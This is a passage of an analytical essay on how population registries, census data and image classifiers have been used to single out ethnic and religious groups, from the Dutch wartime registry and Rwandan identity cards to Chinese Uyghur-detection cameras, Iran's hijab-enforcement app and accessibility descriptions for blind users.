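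Croes and Peter Tammes tested explanations of this kind by comparing Dutch towns. They matched wartime registration lists against a memorial book of the dead to calculate survival rates for 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents. The rates are about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, probably because misspelled names and wrong birthdates led them to count some of the dead as survivors. The differences between towns are far larger than this error.

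| Town | Jewish residents, October 1941 | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25.3% |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35.4% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 23.6% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 45.9% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52.1% |
| Winschoten | 430 | 12.1% |
| Tilburg | 326 | 63.9% |

Every town had registered its Jews in the same way, yet a Jewish resident of Tilburg was about five times as likely to survive as one of Winschoten. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. It was higher where more Jews had converted to Christianity, apparently because converts knew Christians who could help other Jews. It was also higher in more Catholic towns, which surprised Croes, who leaves the explanation to later research.

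Croes goes too far in concluding that near-complete registration can't explain the low national survival rate. Registration may explain why the rate was lower in the Netherlands than in other countries, even though it can't explain why survival differed between Dutch towns that all had a registry. A test of the registry's effect would need some Dutch towns without one, and there weren't any.

Croes has better evidence about people in hiding. He cautiously estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium a similar number hid, and the Germans caught at most 8,240. People in hiding had usually left their registered address, so the card index was much less help in finding them, and searchers relied more on betrayal and persistence. A band of 54 Dutch Nazis, who received a bounty for each person, caught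 about 8,370 Jews in Amsterdam, but it is not known how many of these were in hiding. In the province of Utrecht, the searchers were mostly loosely supervised Dutch detectives who let many people go, sometimes for money, and 51% of the province's Jews survived.

Jewish survival rates also varied between Belgian cities. In Antwerp only 35% of Jews survived, compared with 63% in Brussels. Antwerp's rate was closer to Amsterdam's than to Brussels's, even though Belgium had no registry as thorough as the Dutch one.

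One argument for the Dutch registry's importance has weakened. Seltzer and Anderson wrote that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and that avoiding registration best explained the difference. But Croes found that, nationwide, German Jews, the largest foreign group, survived no more often than Dutch Jews. Although Jews of other nationalities did better, there is little sign that many people of any nationality refused to register.

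The first mass arrests didn't depend on the new index. On 22 February 1941, two days before the deadline for registering, the Germans seized several hundred Jews in Amsterdam. They sent the prisoners to the Buchenwald and then the Mauthausen concentration camp and murdered almost all of them, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Amsterdam*. Mobs in the Russian Empire's pogroms also found their victims without a card index, because they knew which streets Jews lived on.

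A registry matters more when the authorities want to find every member of a group. Soldiers can seize a few hundred people by driving into a Jewish quarter, but it is hard to find 140,000 Jews without a list when many of them live among non-Jews and look much like them. The Dutch registry probably raised the death toll, though nobody has separated its effect from those of the police, the occupation government and the shortage of hiding places.

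### Block maps in the United States

Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau issued the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave counts for small census districts to the military on the West Coast. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The bureau sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal of Japanese Americans to internment camps.

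The law barred the Census Bureau from revealing information about individuals, and the maps named nobody. But the figures still showed on which blocks soldiers would find the most Japanese Americans, as Kenneth Prewitt, a later director of the Bureau, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*.

In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no firm evidence that the Bureau had also released names. They later found it in Commerce Department files, as Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Bureau complied within seven days. Seltzer thought this speed suggested a well-practised procedure. The official reason for the request was a threat to President Roosevelt's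 life, but the threat had allegedly been made 17 months earlier, by a man who had since been hospitalised with schizophrenia.

The release was legal. In March 1942 Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census data for the duration of the war, and the Bureau had helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). It is less clear how much difference the data made, because the government had already decided on the removal and Japanese Americans on the West Coast lived in concentrated, well-known neighbourhoods. The block maps probably saved the army time, and Anderson thinks lists of names would have helped to find people the removal had missed.

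The Bureau faced criticism again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States* (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007) describes two sets of tables that the Bureau made for the Department of Homeland Security. One, from August 2002, listed the cities with more than 1,000 Arab American residents. The other, from December 2003, counted Arab Americans by postal code and country of origin.

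The department said it wanted to put up Arabic signs at airports about how much money travellers could take out of the country. El-Badry and Swanson wonder why this required postal codes, or figures for cities without an airport. They also point out that 98% of Arab Americans spoke fluent English. The privacy group EPIC obtained the documents and found no indication in them that the department had asked for similar data on any other ethnic group (*Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*).

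Any official who knew how to use the Bureau's public website could have looked up the underlying figures. The episode is therefore little evidence that the tables hurt anyone, but it suggests that security agencies look for group data in a crisis and that a low-level employee may supply it without much thought. After the tables became public in 2004, the Bureau announced that it would stop making tables on ethnic groups for law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

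### Identity cards in Rwanda

Belgian colonial officials began to record whether Rwandans were Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in identity booklets in the 1930s, which hardened categories that had been fairly loose. After independence in 1962, Hutu-led governments kept the ethnicity entry, partly to limit the share of Tutsi in schools and public jobs. Local offices also sent the capital monthly population counts and annual lists of residents, both broken down by ethnicity. Seltzer and Anderson report that the organisers of the 1994 genocide used information from this system to plan and carry out the killings, although in 2001 nobody had yet established its role in detail.

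The killers murdered between 800,000 and a million people in about three months. They set up roadblocks, often only a few hundred metres apart, and demanded identity cards. The journalist Richard Dowden reported that the militias needed only the card to decide who lived.

According to Piton's *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* (2019), the extremists who insisted on keeping ethnicity on identity cards didn't trust the cards. For years their newspapers had claimed that Tutsi were using false papers to pass as Hutu, and some Tutsi had done so. During the genocide, the killers therefore also judged people by their build and features, and by what neighbours knew about their families.

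Piton retells the story of Claudette, a young woman whose card said she was Hutu. After a rumour spread that her family was really Tutsi, a delegation travelled to her father's home region to ask about his ancestry and learned that people there had known her grandfather as a Tutsi. The killers murdered both men. Claudette survived by hiding in a convent.

The cards made it quicker to identify Tutsi among strangers, but people without a Tutsi card were not safe. Men at roadblocks also judged people by appearance, and killed some Hutu they mistook for Tutsi. They were doing roughly what an ethnicity classifier does when it infers a person's group from their body without a reliable document.

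### The case for keeping such records

Seltzer and Anderson don't conclude that governments should stop counting minorities. They point out that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed census questions, because programmes against discrimination depend on the figures. Census data helps enforce American voting rights law, for example. Companies that test their software for bias make a similar argument.

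Records can also help convict the perpetrators. Prosecutors used population statistics in the trials of Nazi war criminals and at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Evidence that killers worked from official data can help show that an attack was systematic, which helps distinguish a crime against humanity from a riot. At a trial in Paris in 2018, the Rwandan survivor Eulade Rwigema took his old laminated identity card out of his pocket. He told the court that he had been persecuted because of the card and that the defendant, a former mayor, had signed it.

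Destroying records makes it harder to study persecution and recover stolen property. After the war, the Dutch government destroyed the forms on which Jews had registered, and in 1946 it told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction. Croes and Tammes could measure how many Jews survived in each town only because many municipalities had kept copies of their wartime lists. Families seeking restitution of a stolen house or bank account also need old records to show who owned it and what happened to the owner.

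The Dutch authorities also removed religion from the census and the registry soon after the war. Seltzer and Anderson describe not collecting such data as the ultimate safeguard, but they object that it makes the records less useful and that nobody can be sure which facts a future persecutor will want. Some regimes have targeted city dwellers or the educated. Records without any entry for ethnicity can also be dangerous. During the 1983 riots in Sri Lanka, mobs apparently used lists drawn from voting and tax records to find the homes and businesses of Tamils, the country's largest minority.

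France also restricts what officials and companies can record. A 1978 law prohibited them from keeping computer files of personal data that directly or indirectly revealed someone's racial origin or religion, unless that person expressly agreed. French researchers have argued about ethnic statistics since the 1990s. The demographer Michèle Tribalat said that nobody could measure how the descendants of immigrants were faring without counting them. Her colleague Hervé Le Bras objected that official ethnic categories would strengthen the divisions they were meant to describe. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down a provision that would have made such statistics easier to collect.

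Rwanda's history gives Le Bras some support, since the booklets helped fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi. But they labelled every individual, which an anonymous survey of discrimination doesn't need to do.

### What carries over to image classifiers

The builders' intentions gave little protection in any of these cases. Methorst wanted better administration, and within three years of his article Lentz had turned the system into a registry of Jews. Seltzer and Anderson found that career opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology and fear in the twentieth-century cases they studied. Several of the officials were respected technicians who saw a chance to improve their data. The same could easily be true of engineers who work on a classifier. Legal promises were also unreliable, as the 1942 suspension of census confidentiality shows.

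The block maps suggest that software can put a group at risk even if it reports only totals. A camera network that counted headscarves on each street corner, without storing any faces, would give the police much the same information about Muslim women that the army had about Japanese Americans. A count over a fixed set of test images doesn't carry this risk, because it doesn't show where anyone lives.

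The analogy between registries and visual classifiers is weaker in terms of whom each can find. The Nazi definition of a Jew depended on a person's grandparents, which a camera cannot detect. A skullcap detector in Amsterdam in 1941 would have picked out men in skullcaps but missed most other Jews. From May 1942 the Germans forced Jews in the Netherlands to wear a yellow star, which suggests they had difficulty identifying Jews by sight. A classifier is more dangerous to groups whose members already dress distinctively, or whose faces software can distinguish from their neighbours' at least some of the time.

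Visual classification is also harder to refuse. The Dutch registration depended on people filling in a form, whereas a camera can record them without their cooperation. Even a woman willing to take off her headscarf can do little to change her face. Registry clerks could also help people by falsifying their papers. Another Rwandan survivor, Jovithe Ryaka, told the Paris court that a friend at the local office had once written "Hutu" on his card, saying it would be useful one day. The mayor noticed, fined the clerk and issued a new card marked "Tutsi". An automatic alert involves fewer people who could help in this way, although the police still have to act on it.

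A classifier makes kinds of errors that were mostly absent from the Dutch card index, and it doesn't supply a name or address on its own. It can find only people who pass a camera. This is a serious limitation for a government that wants to round up a whole population, but it matters less when the government is looking for people who have left their registered homes. Croes's evidence suggests that such searches had a large effect on survival in the Netherlands. Even for those searches, software that recognised individuals from their identity card photographs would have been more useful than software that guessed who was Jewish.

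The greatest danger comes from combining a visible marker with a file on each person. In 1884, the American authorities at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona made every man wear a brass tag. Its shape showed his tribe, and its letter and number identified his entry in a book. An officer looking for deer poachers could walk down a line of men and, without speaking, pick out the culprits by reading their tags.

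A government that has photographs of all its citizens could now do something similar without any tags, by running an ethnicity classifier over passport pictures and adding the results to each person's file. Police in Xinjiang don't need to do this, because Chinese identity records already state ethnicity. But in France or the Netherlands, it would partly restore information that the authorities deliberately chose not to keep, and anyone the software misclassified would have the wrong ethnicity on file.

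## How image software has been used to single out groups

Most of the documented cases come from China, where the main targets have been Uyghurs. The evidence is patents, product pages, test reports, tenders (public invitations to bid for a contract) and a very small number of records of cameras in use. The type of document behind a claim matters a lot, because a company may never build what it patents and a police department may never switch on a feature it buys.

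### What Chinese companies built

In January 2018 the telecoms company Huawei tested whether face recognition software from Megvii, a Chinese start-up, would run on Huawei's servers and cameras. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) recounts how researchers found the results on Huawei's public website, though they were marked confidential. The software passed tests of dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alarm". The document doesn't show that anyone installed the combined system, but the alarm's place on a checklist of basic functions suggests that the feature had become ordinary.

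Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application. A week later it added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. But in July 2018 Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had applied for a patent on a system that classifies passers-by as either Uyghur or Han, China's majority group. Healy describes the application in a report to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. The application is hard to reconcile with Huawei's claim not to develop such systems, though it isn't evidence that Huawei sold one.

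Megvii said that it did not design or customise its products to label ethnic groups, and it would not discuss the test on the record. But its June 2019 patent application describes sorting people into "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown" and connecting the system directly to police face recognition. Several smaller firms applied for similar patents. The application from the search company Baidu mentions ethnicity but no particular group, so it is much weaker evidence.

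After researchers found a function focused on ethnicity in Dahua's code, the company denied selling one, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. Researchers then found sales documents that offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings". One, from March 2020, lists "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the types of people the software can track. Nobody outside Dahua and its customers knows how they decided who belonged in that category. Healy notes reports that a full beard or regular visits to a mosque could be enough, and Dahua's developer kit offered beard analysis.

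Dahua's larger rival Hikvision has repeatedly distanced itself from the technology. It demonstrated "ethnic minority" detection at a conference in 2018, and the *New York Times* later reported that the company had begun phasing out the feature that same year. Yet from April 2019 Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han. The company deleted the page that November, after IPVM asked about it.

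In July 2022 Hikvision again said that it had stopped offering Uyghur detection. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that five months later a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection in its "standard configuration". Another firm won the contract, so this doesn't prove that Hikvision itself sold the feature that year. The county may have copied the wording from an old catalogue, but even then officials were willing to leave Uyghur detection in.

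Hikvision also advertised jobs labeling pictures and videos at an armed police camp in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and required applicants to be Han. The work could have been used to help detect Uyghurs, but Healy could not establish which product it was for. Hikvision said the jobs served commercial customers and denied having a research institute there.

Alibaba used the same label in content moderation. Its moderation service, "Cloud Shield", screened for pornography, political material and spam. A programmers' guide to the service also listed "Is it Uyghur?" among the checks the software could run on a face. Elsewhere the guide used the phrase "minority (Uyghur)", as if the two words meant the same thing. Alibaba said that it had only tested the Uyghur detection feature and that no customer had used it. Two other Alibaba guides listed minority detection for video, which would suit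 surveillance better.

The labels could be crude. A 2020 developer kit from Tiandy, another large camera company, classified people's race as "yellow", "black", "white" or "the Uyghurs". Foreign companies were also involved. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm had promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019.

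### What the police asked for

Chinese companies had good commercial reasons to offer ethnicity detection because police standards included it. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security drafted, but never published, a standard for face recognition in surveillance cameras that included the entry "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". A standard it did publish that year specifies that systems should detect ethnicity and skin colour, without naming any group, and several later national and local standards contain similar wording. These standards officially only recommend the feature, but a supplier of the standards told researchers that buyers should treat "recommended" as mandatory.

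Surveillance companies helped write some of China's ethnic-tracking standards, according to Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*. The standards classify people by dozens of characteristics, including eyebrow size. Because the firms helped write them, it is hard to say whether the police already wanted ethnicity detection or the firms encouraged them to want it.

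Tenders are better evidence of demand because each comes from a particular office with money to spend. IPVM found 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 that required Uyghur detection, none of them in Xinjiang. The buyers included police in Gansu province and Beijing's Chaoyang district, a court in the southern city of Yulin, and an armed police unit in Qingdao. The Yulin court wanted software that recognised "Uyghur, Han" as facial attributes. In the eastern city of Suqian, a project to modernise old housing estates required cameras that recorded each passer-by's age and gender, whether they wore glasses, and whether they were Uyghur.

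Twelve is probably an undercount, since many Chinese tenders never appear online or soon disappear. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019) reports that the *New York Times* found almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology from 2018 on. Some of these projects are presumably among the twelve.

The location of these buyers makes sense. Uyghurs are a bit under half of Xinjiang's population, so an alarm for every Uyghur face in Kashgar would be useless. In a city with very few Uyghurs, the same alarm gives the police a short list of people to look at, including anyone the software misidentifies.

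### Evidence of use

The strongest evidence that police have run such a system comes from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the authorities there had run 500,000 checks in one month on whether residents were Uyghur. That total includes repeat checks of the same people, since the cameras would have scanned a commuter again every day. The figure doesn't show how many faces the software flagged, or whether an officer stopped anyone as a result.

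Shanghai's Xuhui district is the most detailed recent case. Table.Media's *How Shanghai uses AI cameras to monitor and track Uyghurs* (2024) drew on five police tenders from Shanghai, Chengdu and Zhejiang province, the latest from 2023. All five explicitly required software that identifies Uyghurs and raises an alert. According to the news agency ANI, the Xuhui software had to work on pictures from 3,700 cameras, show where Uyghurs were and whom they met, and compare their faces with the police database. Uyghurs were the only one of China's 56 recognised ethnic groups that the software was required to identify.

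Table.Media wrote that the authorities "plan to procure" this software, but an IPVM report, reposted as Turkistan Press' *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* (2024), described the Xuhui system as already running in 14 police stations. IPVM relied on the project's documents, so the report is better evidence that the system was installed than of how officers use its alerts. The police expected to capture 25.9 million faces a day. If that figure covers the same 3,700 cameras, each one would record about 7,000 faces daily, far more than any officer could sort by eye. The system stores each face with a time and place and matches it to one of more than 50 million personal files, so a guess about someone's ethnicity can end up next to their name.

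### How much of the surveillance depends on classifying faces

Police in Xinjiang have more direct ways of finding Uyghurs, none of which require software that can recognise a Uyghur face. The region's main policing platform collects data on all residents, including the movements of their phones, identity cards and vehicles, according to Human Rights Watch. It flags people for things like using an unusual amount of electricity or leaving their home area without permission.

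Kang describes how administrators in Xinjiang sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often with a score out of 100. People lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. An image classifier could detect a beard, but a neighbour or police officer could also report one. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance against crime and terrorism and does not target any ethnicity.

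The experience of Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, shows how little appearance can matter once someone has shown an identity card. Zhou belongs to the Hui, a mostly Muslim minority whose members often look much like Han Chinese. She could usually get past checkpoints by dressing like a rich city student and claiming to have forgotten her card. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* recounts that one day in 2019 she forgot to pretend. When she put her card on the scanner at a shopping mall and looked into the camera, an alarm went off at once, though a classifier judging only by appearance would probably have let her through.

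Ordinary face recognition can also reveal religion if the camera is at a place of worship. One Hikvision contract in Xinjiang's Moyu county required a face recognition camera at the entrance of each of the county's 967 mosques. Such cameras let police identify who enters a mosque without having to detect skullcaps or beards. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) reports that footage from the company's cameras led to the detention of specific Uyghurs. This link to harm is much firmer than any found for the ethnicity feature, though it concerns Hikvision's cameras in general.

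Police outside Xinjiang also sometimes start with names. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* reports that the Hangzhou police sought a system in 2022 to track Uyghur students and mark their positions on a map. A university already knows who its students are, so face classification is most useful for finding Uyghurs the police don't know about, such as visitors or unregistered workers. IPVM attributes this purpose to the Xuhui system.

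### More recent evidence from China

The largest recent study of Chinese surveillance contracts provides stronger evidence of wider surveillance than of ethnicity detection. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used about 346,000 purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi found that police were buying biometric systems that use AI, and that Hikvision remained a major manufacturer despite American sanctions.

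C4ADS searched contract records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any record that contained at least two. Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that the search flagged 368 contracts for Xinjiang, 55 of which listed the police as the buyer. A contract could be flagged without having anything to do with ethnicity. The researchers warn that the most sensitive purchases may never appear on a government website.

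A more suggestive phrase among the security terms behind the search was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", as translated in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The terms came from language commonly used in the security system, so some office has probably asked for such an alarm. The phrase doesn't show whether the alarm responds to a face or to an identity card like Zhou's.

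China's new Ethnic Unity Law, in force since mid-2026, promotes a single national identity and, among other things, makes Mandarin the basic language of schools. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) expect the state to use AI to delete forbidden content, process minority languages and produce approved material. Content controls in minority languages are still inconsistent. Chinese models that Lopez tested wrote hate speech when asked in Kazakh or Mongolian.

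These concern text and speech, and the essay is not evidence that cameras sort people by face. But the law requires local governments to strengthen early warning of "major risks" in ethnic affairs, and an official could cite that requirement as a reason to buy such cameras.

Future purchases of software that can detect ethnicity may be harder to identify. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* describes how Chinese authorities are now adding AI to their existing cameras. With older software, a police department that wanted to detect Uyghurs had to request that feature, and researchers could find the word "Uyghur" in the tender. If an officer can type a description into a general vision-language model, the contract need only mention video search.

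### Headscarf enforcement in Iran

In Iran a woman's bare hair is itself the offence, so the police need only to notice it and find out who she is.

In March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described several ways the authorities enforce the compulsory hijab. One is an app called Nazer, which lets police and approved members of the public report an uncovered woman in a vehicle. The user enters the number plate, place and time. The app alerts the police, and the registered owner receives a text message warning that the police may impound the vehicle if it happens again. In 2024 the authorities extended the app to women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

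Nazer doesn't need an image classifier because human informers watch for women without headscarves. The number plate is then used instead of face recognition to identify the woman, though unreliably, since the car may belong to her father or a taxi company. A headscarf detector connected to traffic cameras could replace the informers and monitor cars continuously. Because this would require very little new technology, the Iranian case is a more worrying precedent for simple marker detectors than any of the Chinese ones.

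The investigators also reported that the authorities had flown drones over Tehran and southern Iran to watch for uncovered women. It is unclear whether software or an officer watching the footage spots the women. The face recognition software at the gate of the Tehran university could at least identify by name a student whose hair was showing.

### Ethnicity analytics in Russia

In 2021 IPVM found that four Russian companies, AxxonSoft, NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs, had software that could classify faces by race or ethnicity. This was not evidence that police had used it. But NtechLab had supplied face recognition for Moscow's street cameras, so it already had a customer with the cameras and the power to act on an alert.

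Russian media reported in 2025 that St Petersburg had begun to equip some of its cameras with ethnicity recognition, which a city official presented as a way to prevent ethnic enclaves. An official announcement is stronger evidence of intent than a product brochure, and this one suggests that China's government is not the only one that wants such systems. But it provides little evidence of how well the software works or what happens to the people it picks out.

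### Religious tattoos in American research

In 2014 NIST, the US standards agency, launched a research project on tattoo recognition with support from the FBI. It gave outside research groups about 15,000 tattoo images, many of them taken from prisoners and people under arrest. The groups tested their software on tasks such as detecting whether a picture contained a tattoo and matching two photographs of the same tattoo.

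Matching two photographs of one tattoo is a way of recognising an individual, much like matching fingerprints. Another task, finding similar tattoos on different people, is closer to group inference, because a search that starts with one man's crucifix tattoo will return other people with crucifix tattoos, most of whom are probably Christians. The software was much worse at this than at matching photographs of a single tattoo.

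The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected in 2016 that the collection contained many religious images, and that the researchers had used prisoners' tattoos without enough thought for their privacy or freedom of religion. It also pointed to project material that treated tattoos as clues to a person's gang, religion or politics. Police have a legitimate interest in some of this information, since a gang tattoo can help solve a murder, but software that can group people by gang symbols can just as easily group them by religious ones, such as a cross.

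The project stayed at the research stage, and the tests themselves had no consequences for the people in the pictures. The objection was to what the police might later do with the methods, and Moreau objects to the study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students for the same reason.

### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents have an app, Mobile Fortify, that people sometimes mention alongside Uyghur alarms, though it works quite differently. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app looks for a match among photographs the government already holds, many of them taken at the border. If it finds one, it can show the agent the person's name, date of birth and information about their immigration status. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025.

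Agents using Mobile Fortify may choose whose face to scan on the basis of how people look, although the app itself does not estimate ethnicity. In September 2025 the US Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order that had barred agents in the Los Angeles area from stopping people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, their language, their type of work or their location. An agent can therefore judge a person's ethnicity by eye, where Shanghai uses a classifier, and then use the app to identify the person.

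A rule against ethnicity classifiers wouldn't cover this app, though a match can have severe consequences. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials treated a match as conclusive and would let an agent disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American.

### What the cases have in common

The systems detect different things, but most are bought by governments, include a way to identify people, and have consequences for those they flag.

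| System | Who uses it | How it leads to a person | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur detection in Xuhui | District police | Match with police files | Police alert |
| Alibaba's Cloud Shield | Operators of online services | No link described | Review or removal of a picture |
| Nazer in Iran | Police and approved informers | Number plate | Warning, loss of the vehicle |
| NIST's tattoo tests | Research groups | Photographs taken in custody | Nothing in the tests |
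| Mobile Fortify | Immigration agents | Match with government photographs | Detention |

The link to identification seems to matter more than the classifier's sophistication. People lose their cars because of Nazer, even though it has no classifier. Alibaba's ethnicity label is technically far more ambitious but had no known way to trace a person. When an AI model receives a request for a headscarf detector, the code that handles the results could therefore be more informative than the detector itself. A program that writes each detection to a table with a time, a camera number and a face image has most of what the Xuhui police asked for.

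A government buyer is a less reliable sign. Governments may account for most of the documented cases partly because their use of such software is easier to discover. They publish tenders, answer to UN investigators and sometimes leak, whereas a landlord or nightclub that screened visitors by ethnicity would leave hardly any public trace.

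## What accessibility, content moderation and research need

Blind people, content moderators and bias researchers have the strongest case for classifiers that detect religious and ethnic markers. For most of their purposes, it is enough to detect a headscarf or a turban without inferring anyone's religion, and some purposes need no such classifier. The main exceptions are blind users who want to know someone's ethnicity and researchers who measure how software treats ethnic groups.

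### Describing people to blind users

In March 2023, Be My Eyes started testing Be My AI, an app that describes photographs, with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. OpenAI reported that by September the app had 16,000 testers, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. The descriptions were sometimes wrong. One tester complained that the app had "very confidently" described a menu item that didn't exist, and Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on it to read prescriptions or cross the street.

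Many requests to such apps don't concern people. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study of blind and low-vision users, participants wanted to know things like the expiry date on a salad, the colour of a shirt, and whether a dropped earphone was lying on the floor. A model can help with all of these without detecting any religious or ethnic marker.

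Descriptions of people are harder, and the Be My AI testers kept asking for them. One tester wrote that it had been "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died. But providing these descriptions requires deciding what words the app should use.

Two years before the pilot, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues asked 25 people this question for *It's Complicated* (2021). All of them used screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud, and all were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Nineteen knew of times when others had got their race or gender wrong.

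If describers knew the person, or could look up how she described herself, the participants wanted them to use her own words. Otherwise, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details, such as skin tone or hairstyle, to identity labels such as race. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. A describer who knows how the person identifies could write "a Black, disabled, non-binary person", and one who doesn't could write "a person with darker skin".

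The interviews were about race, gender and disability, but the same preference applied to religion would favour "a woman in a headscarf" over "a Muslim woman". Even when the software has recognised the scarf correctly, the second description may be wrong, because the woman could be Sikh or Hindu, or could have lost her hair to chemotherapy.

Describing only what is visible works less well for people who have never seen. Eight participants had no visual memories of people's features. One participant, Hoang, wondered what "medium skin tone" means to someone who can't perceive colour. "A small white crocheted cap" may mean just as little to a listener who has never learned that many Muslim men wear one. An app could explain the object ("a kind of cap that many Muslim men wear") without stating the man's own religion. Two participants disagreed with describing only what is visible, because they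 thought a sighted describer who had made an assumption about someone's identity should share it with blind people.

Sometimes people do want the label. Nineteen participants said that information about appearance mattered when a conversation was about identity. Sophie, who is Indian, learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague mentioned it in a conversation about unequal pay. She thought the two of them might have talked about such things sooner if she had known. Another participant, Bassam, wanted to know whether a shop's new owner was Korean but didn't like to ask, so he remarked that the previous owners had been a Korean family and waited for the reply.

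Microsoft describes research in which blind people wanted different details about the same picture depending on where they found it. One participant wanted to know the race and gender of the board members pictured on an employer's website. An app could often answer this without guessing, by looking up how the board members describe themselves. It can't do that for a stranger on a bus, so a rule against inferring ethnicity does leave blind users without an answer there.

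*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports people's experiences with the finished app. One user was pleased to learn from a description that her friend was East Asian, which she said blind people "don't know" all the time. The app had evidently inferred the friend's ethnicity, although OpenAI had trained its model to refuse most questions about race. Eight users had problems with how the app described people, mostly with gender and age. In one case it mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair. One user objected to "an old woman" and suggested "a woman with grey hair", the same preference for visible detail that Bennett and colleagues found.

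Users of Be My AI can ask follow-up questions, so the app doesn't have to mention everything at once. This helps with another worry among Bennett's participants, that always mentioning race gives it more weight than a sighted person would. An app could mention a headscarf when it mentions other clothes, and describe skin tone only if the user asks.

Bennett and colleagues also asked whether future AI systems should describe people's race, gender and disabilities. Six participants wanted companies to release such features and improve them later. Nine wanted companies to fix the problems first, and ten doubted that AI descriptions were appropriate given how much discrimination already existed. The researchers had recruited through activist groups and warned that their participants probably knew more about AI bias than most blind people. Image models have also improved a lot since 2021, which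 weakens the objections about errors but not those about what companies do with the data.

Of the 25 participants, 24 thought people should be able to choose whether software analyses them to produce a description. A social network can offer its members this choice, but a blind person who points a phone at a crowded station platform can't ask everyone there, though sighted people don't ask before looking either.

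The difference is that software can keep a record. If a pair of smart glasses described every passer-by and stored the descriptions with a time and place, it would collect much the same data as a police camera, whatever the wearer intended. Bennett and colleagues cite research suggesting that passers-by are more accepting of surveillance technology when they know it helps a disabled person, which makes accessibility a convenient cover for surveillance. An honest developer can have the app delete each picture after describing it, or process pictures on the phone. The developer then loses real pictures for improving the app, and the user can't go back to an old description, but neither loss seems large next to the risk.

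### Recognising whom a meme attacks

The caption "They should all go back where they came from" is a harmless joke above a picture of geese and an attack above a picture of women in headscarves, so a filter that checks only the text can't tell the two memes apart. Facebook built this difficulty into the meme collection it released for its 2020 contest by including harmless memes made by changing either the picture or the text of a hateful one. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), the paper on that collection, reports that attacks on race and religion were the most common.

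To catch the second meme, the filter has to predict that viewers will take the women for Muslims. This is close to group inference, but the conclusion is about the message. The meme would still attack Muslims if the women were Sikhs or actresses, so the filter doesn't need to infer their actual religion or store it. Labeling the women as Muslim would add nothing useful for a moderator who already has the output "this meme attacks Muslims."

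Moderators work faster when software identifies the kind of attack it has found, according to research cited in *ExPO-HM*. In 2021, Meta added finer labels to the contest memes, which made it possible to test whether models can do this. Of the 8,500 memes in the training set, 1,078 are labeled as attacks on religion and 1,008 as attacks on race. Labels for sex, nationality and disability are less common. The labels are still fairly coarse, so a model gets full marks for answering "religion" without distinguishing an attack on Muslims from one on Jews.

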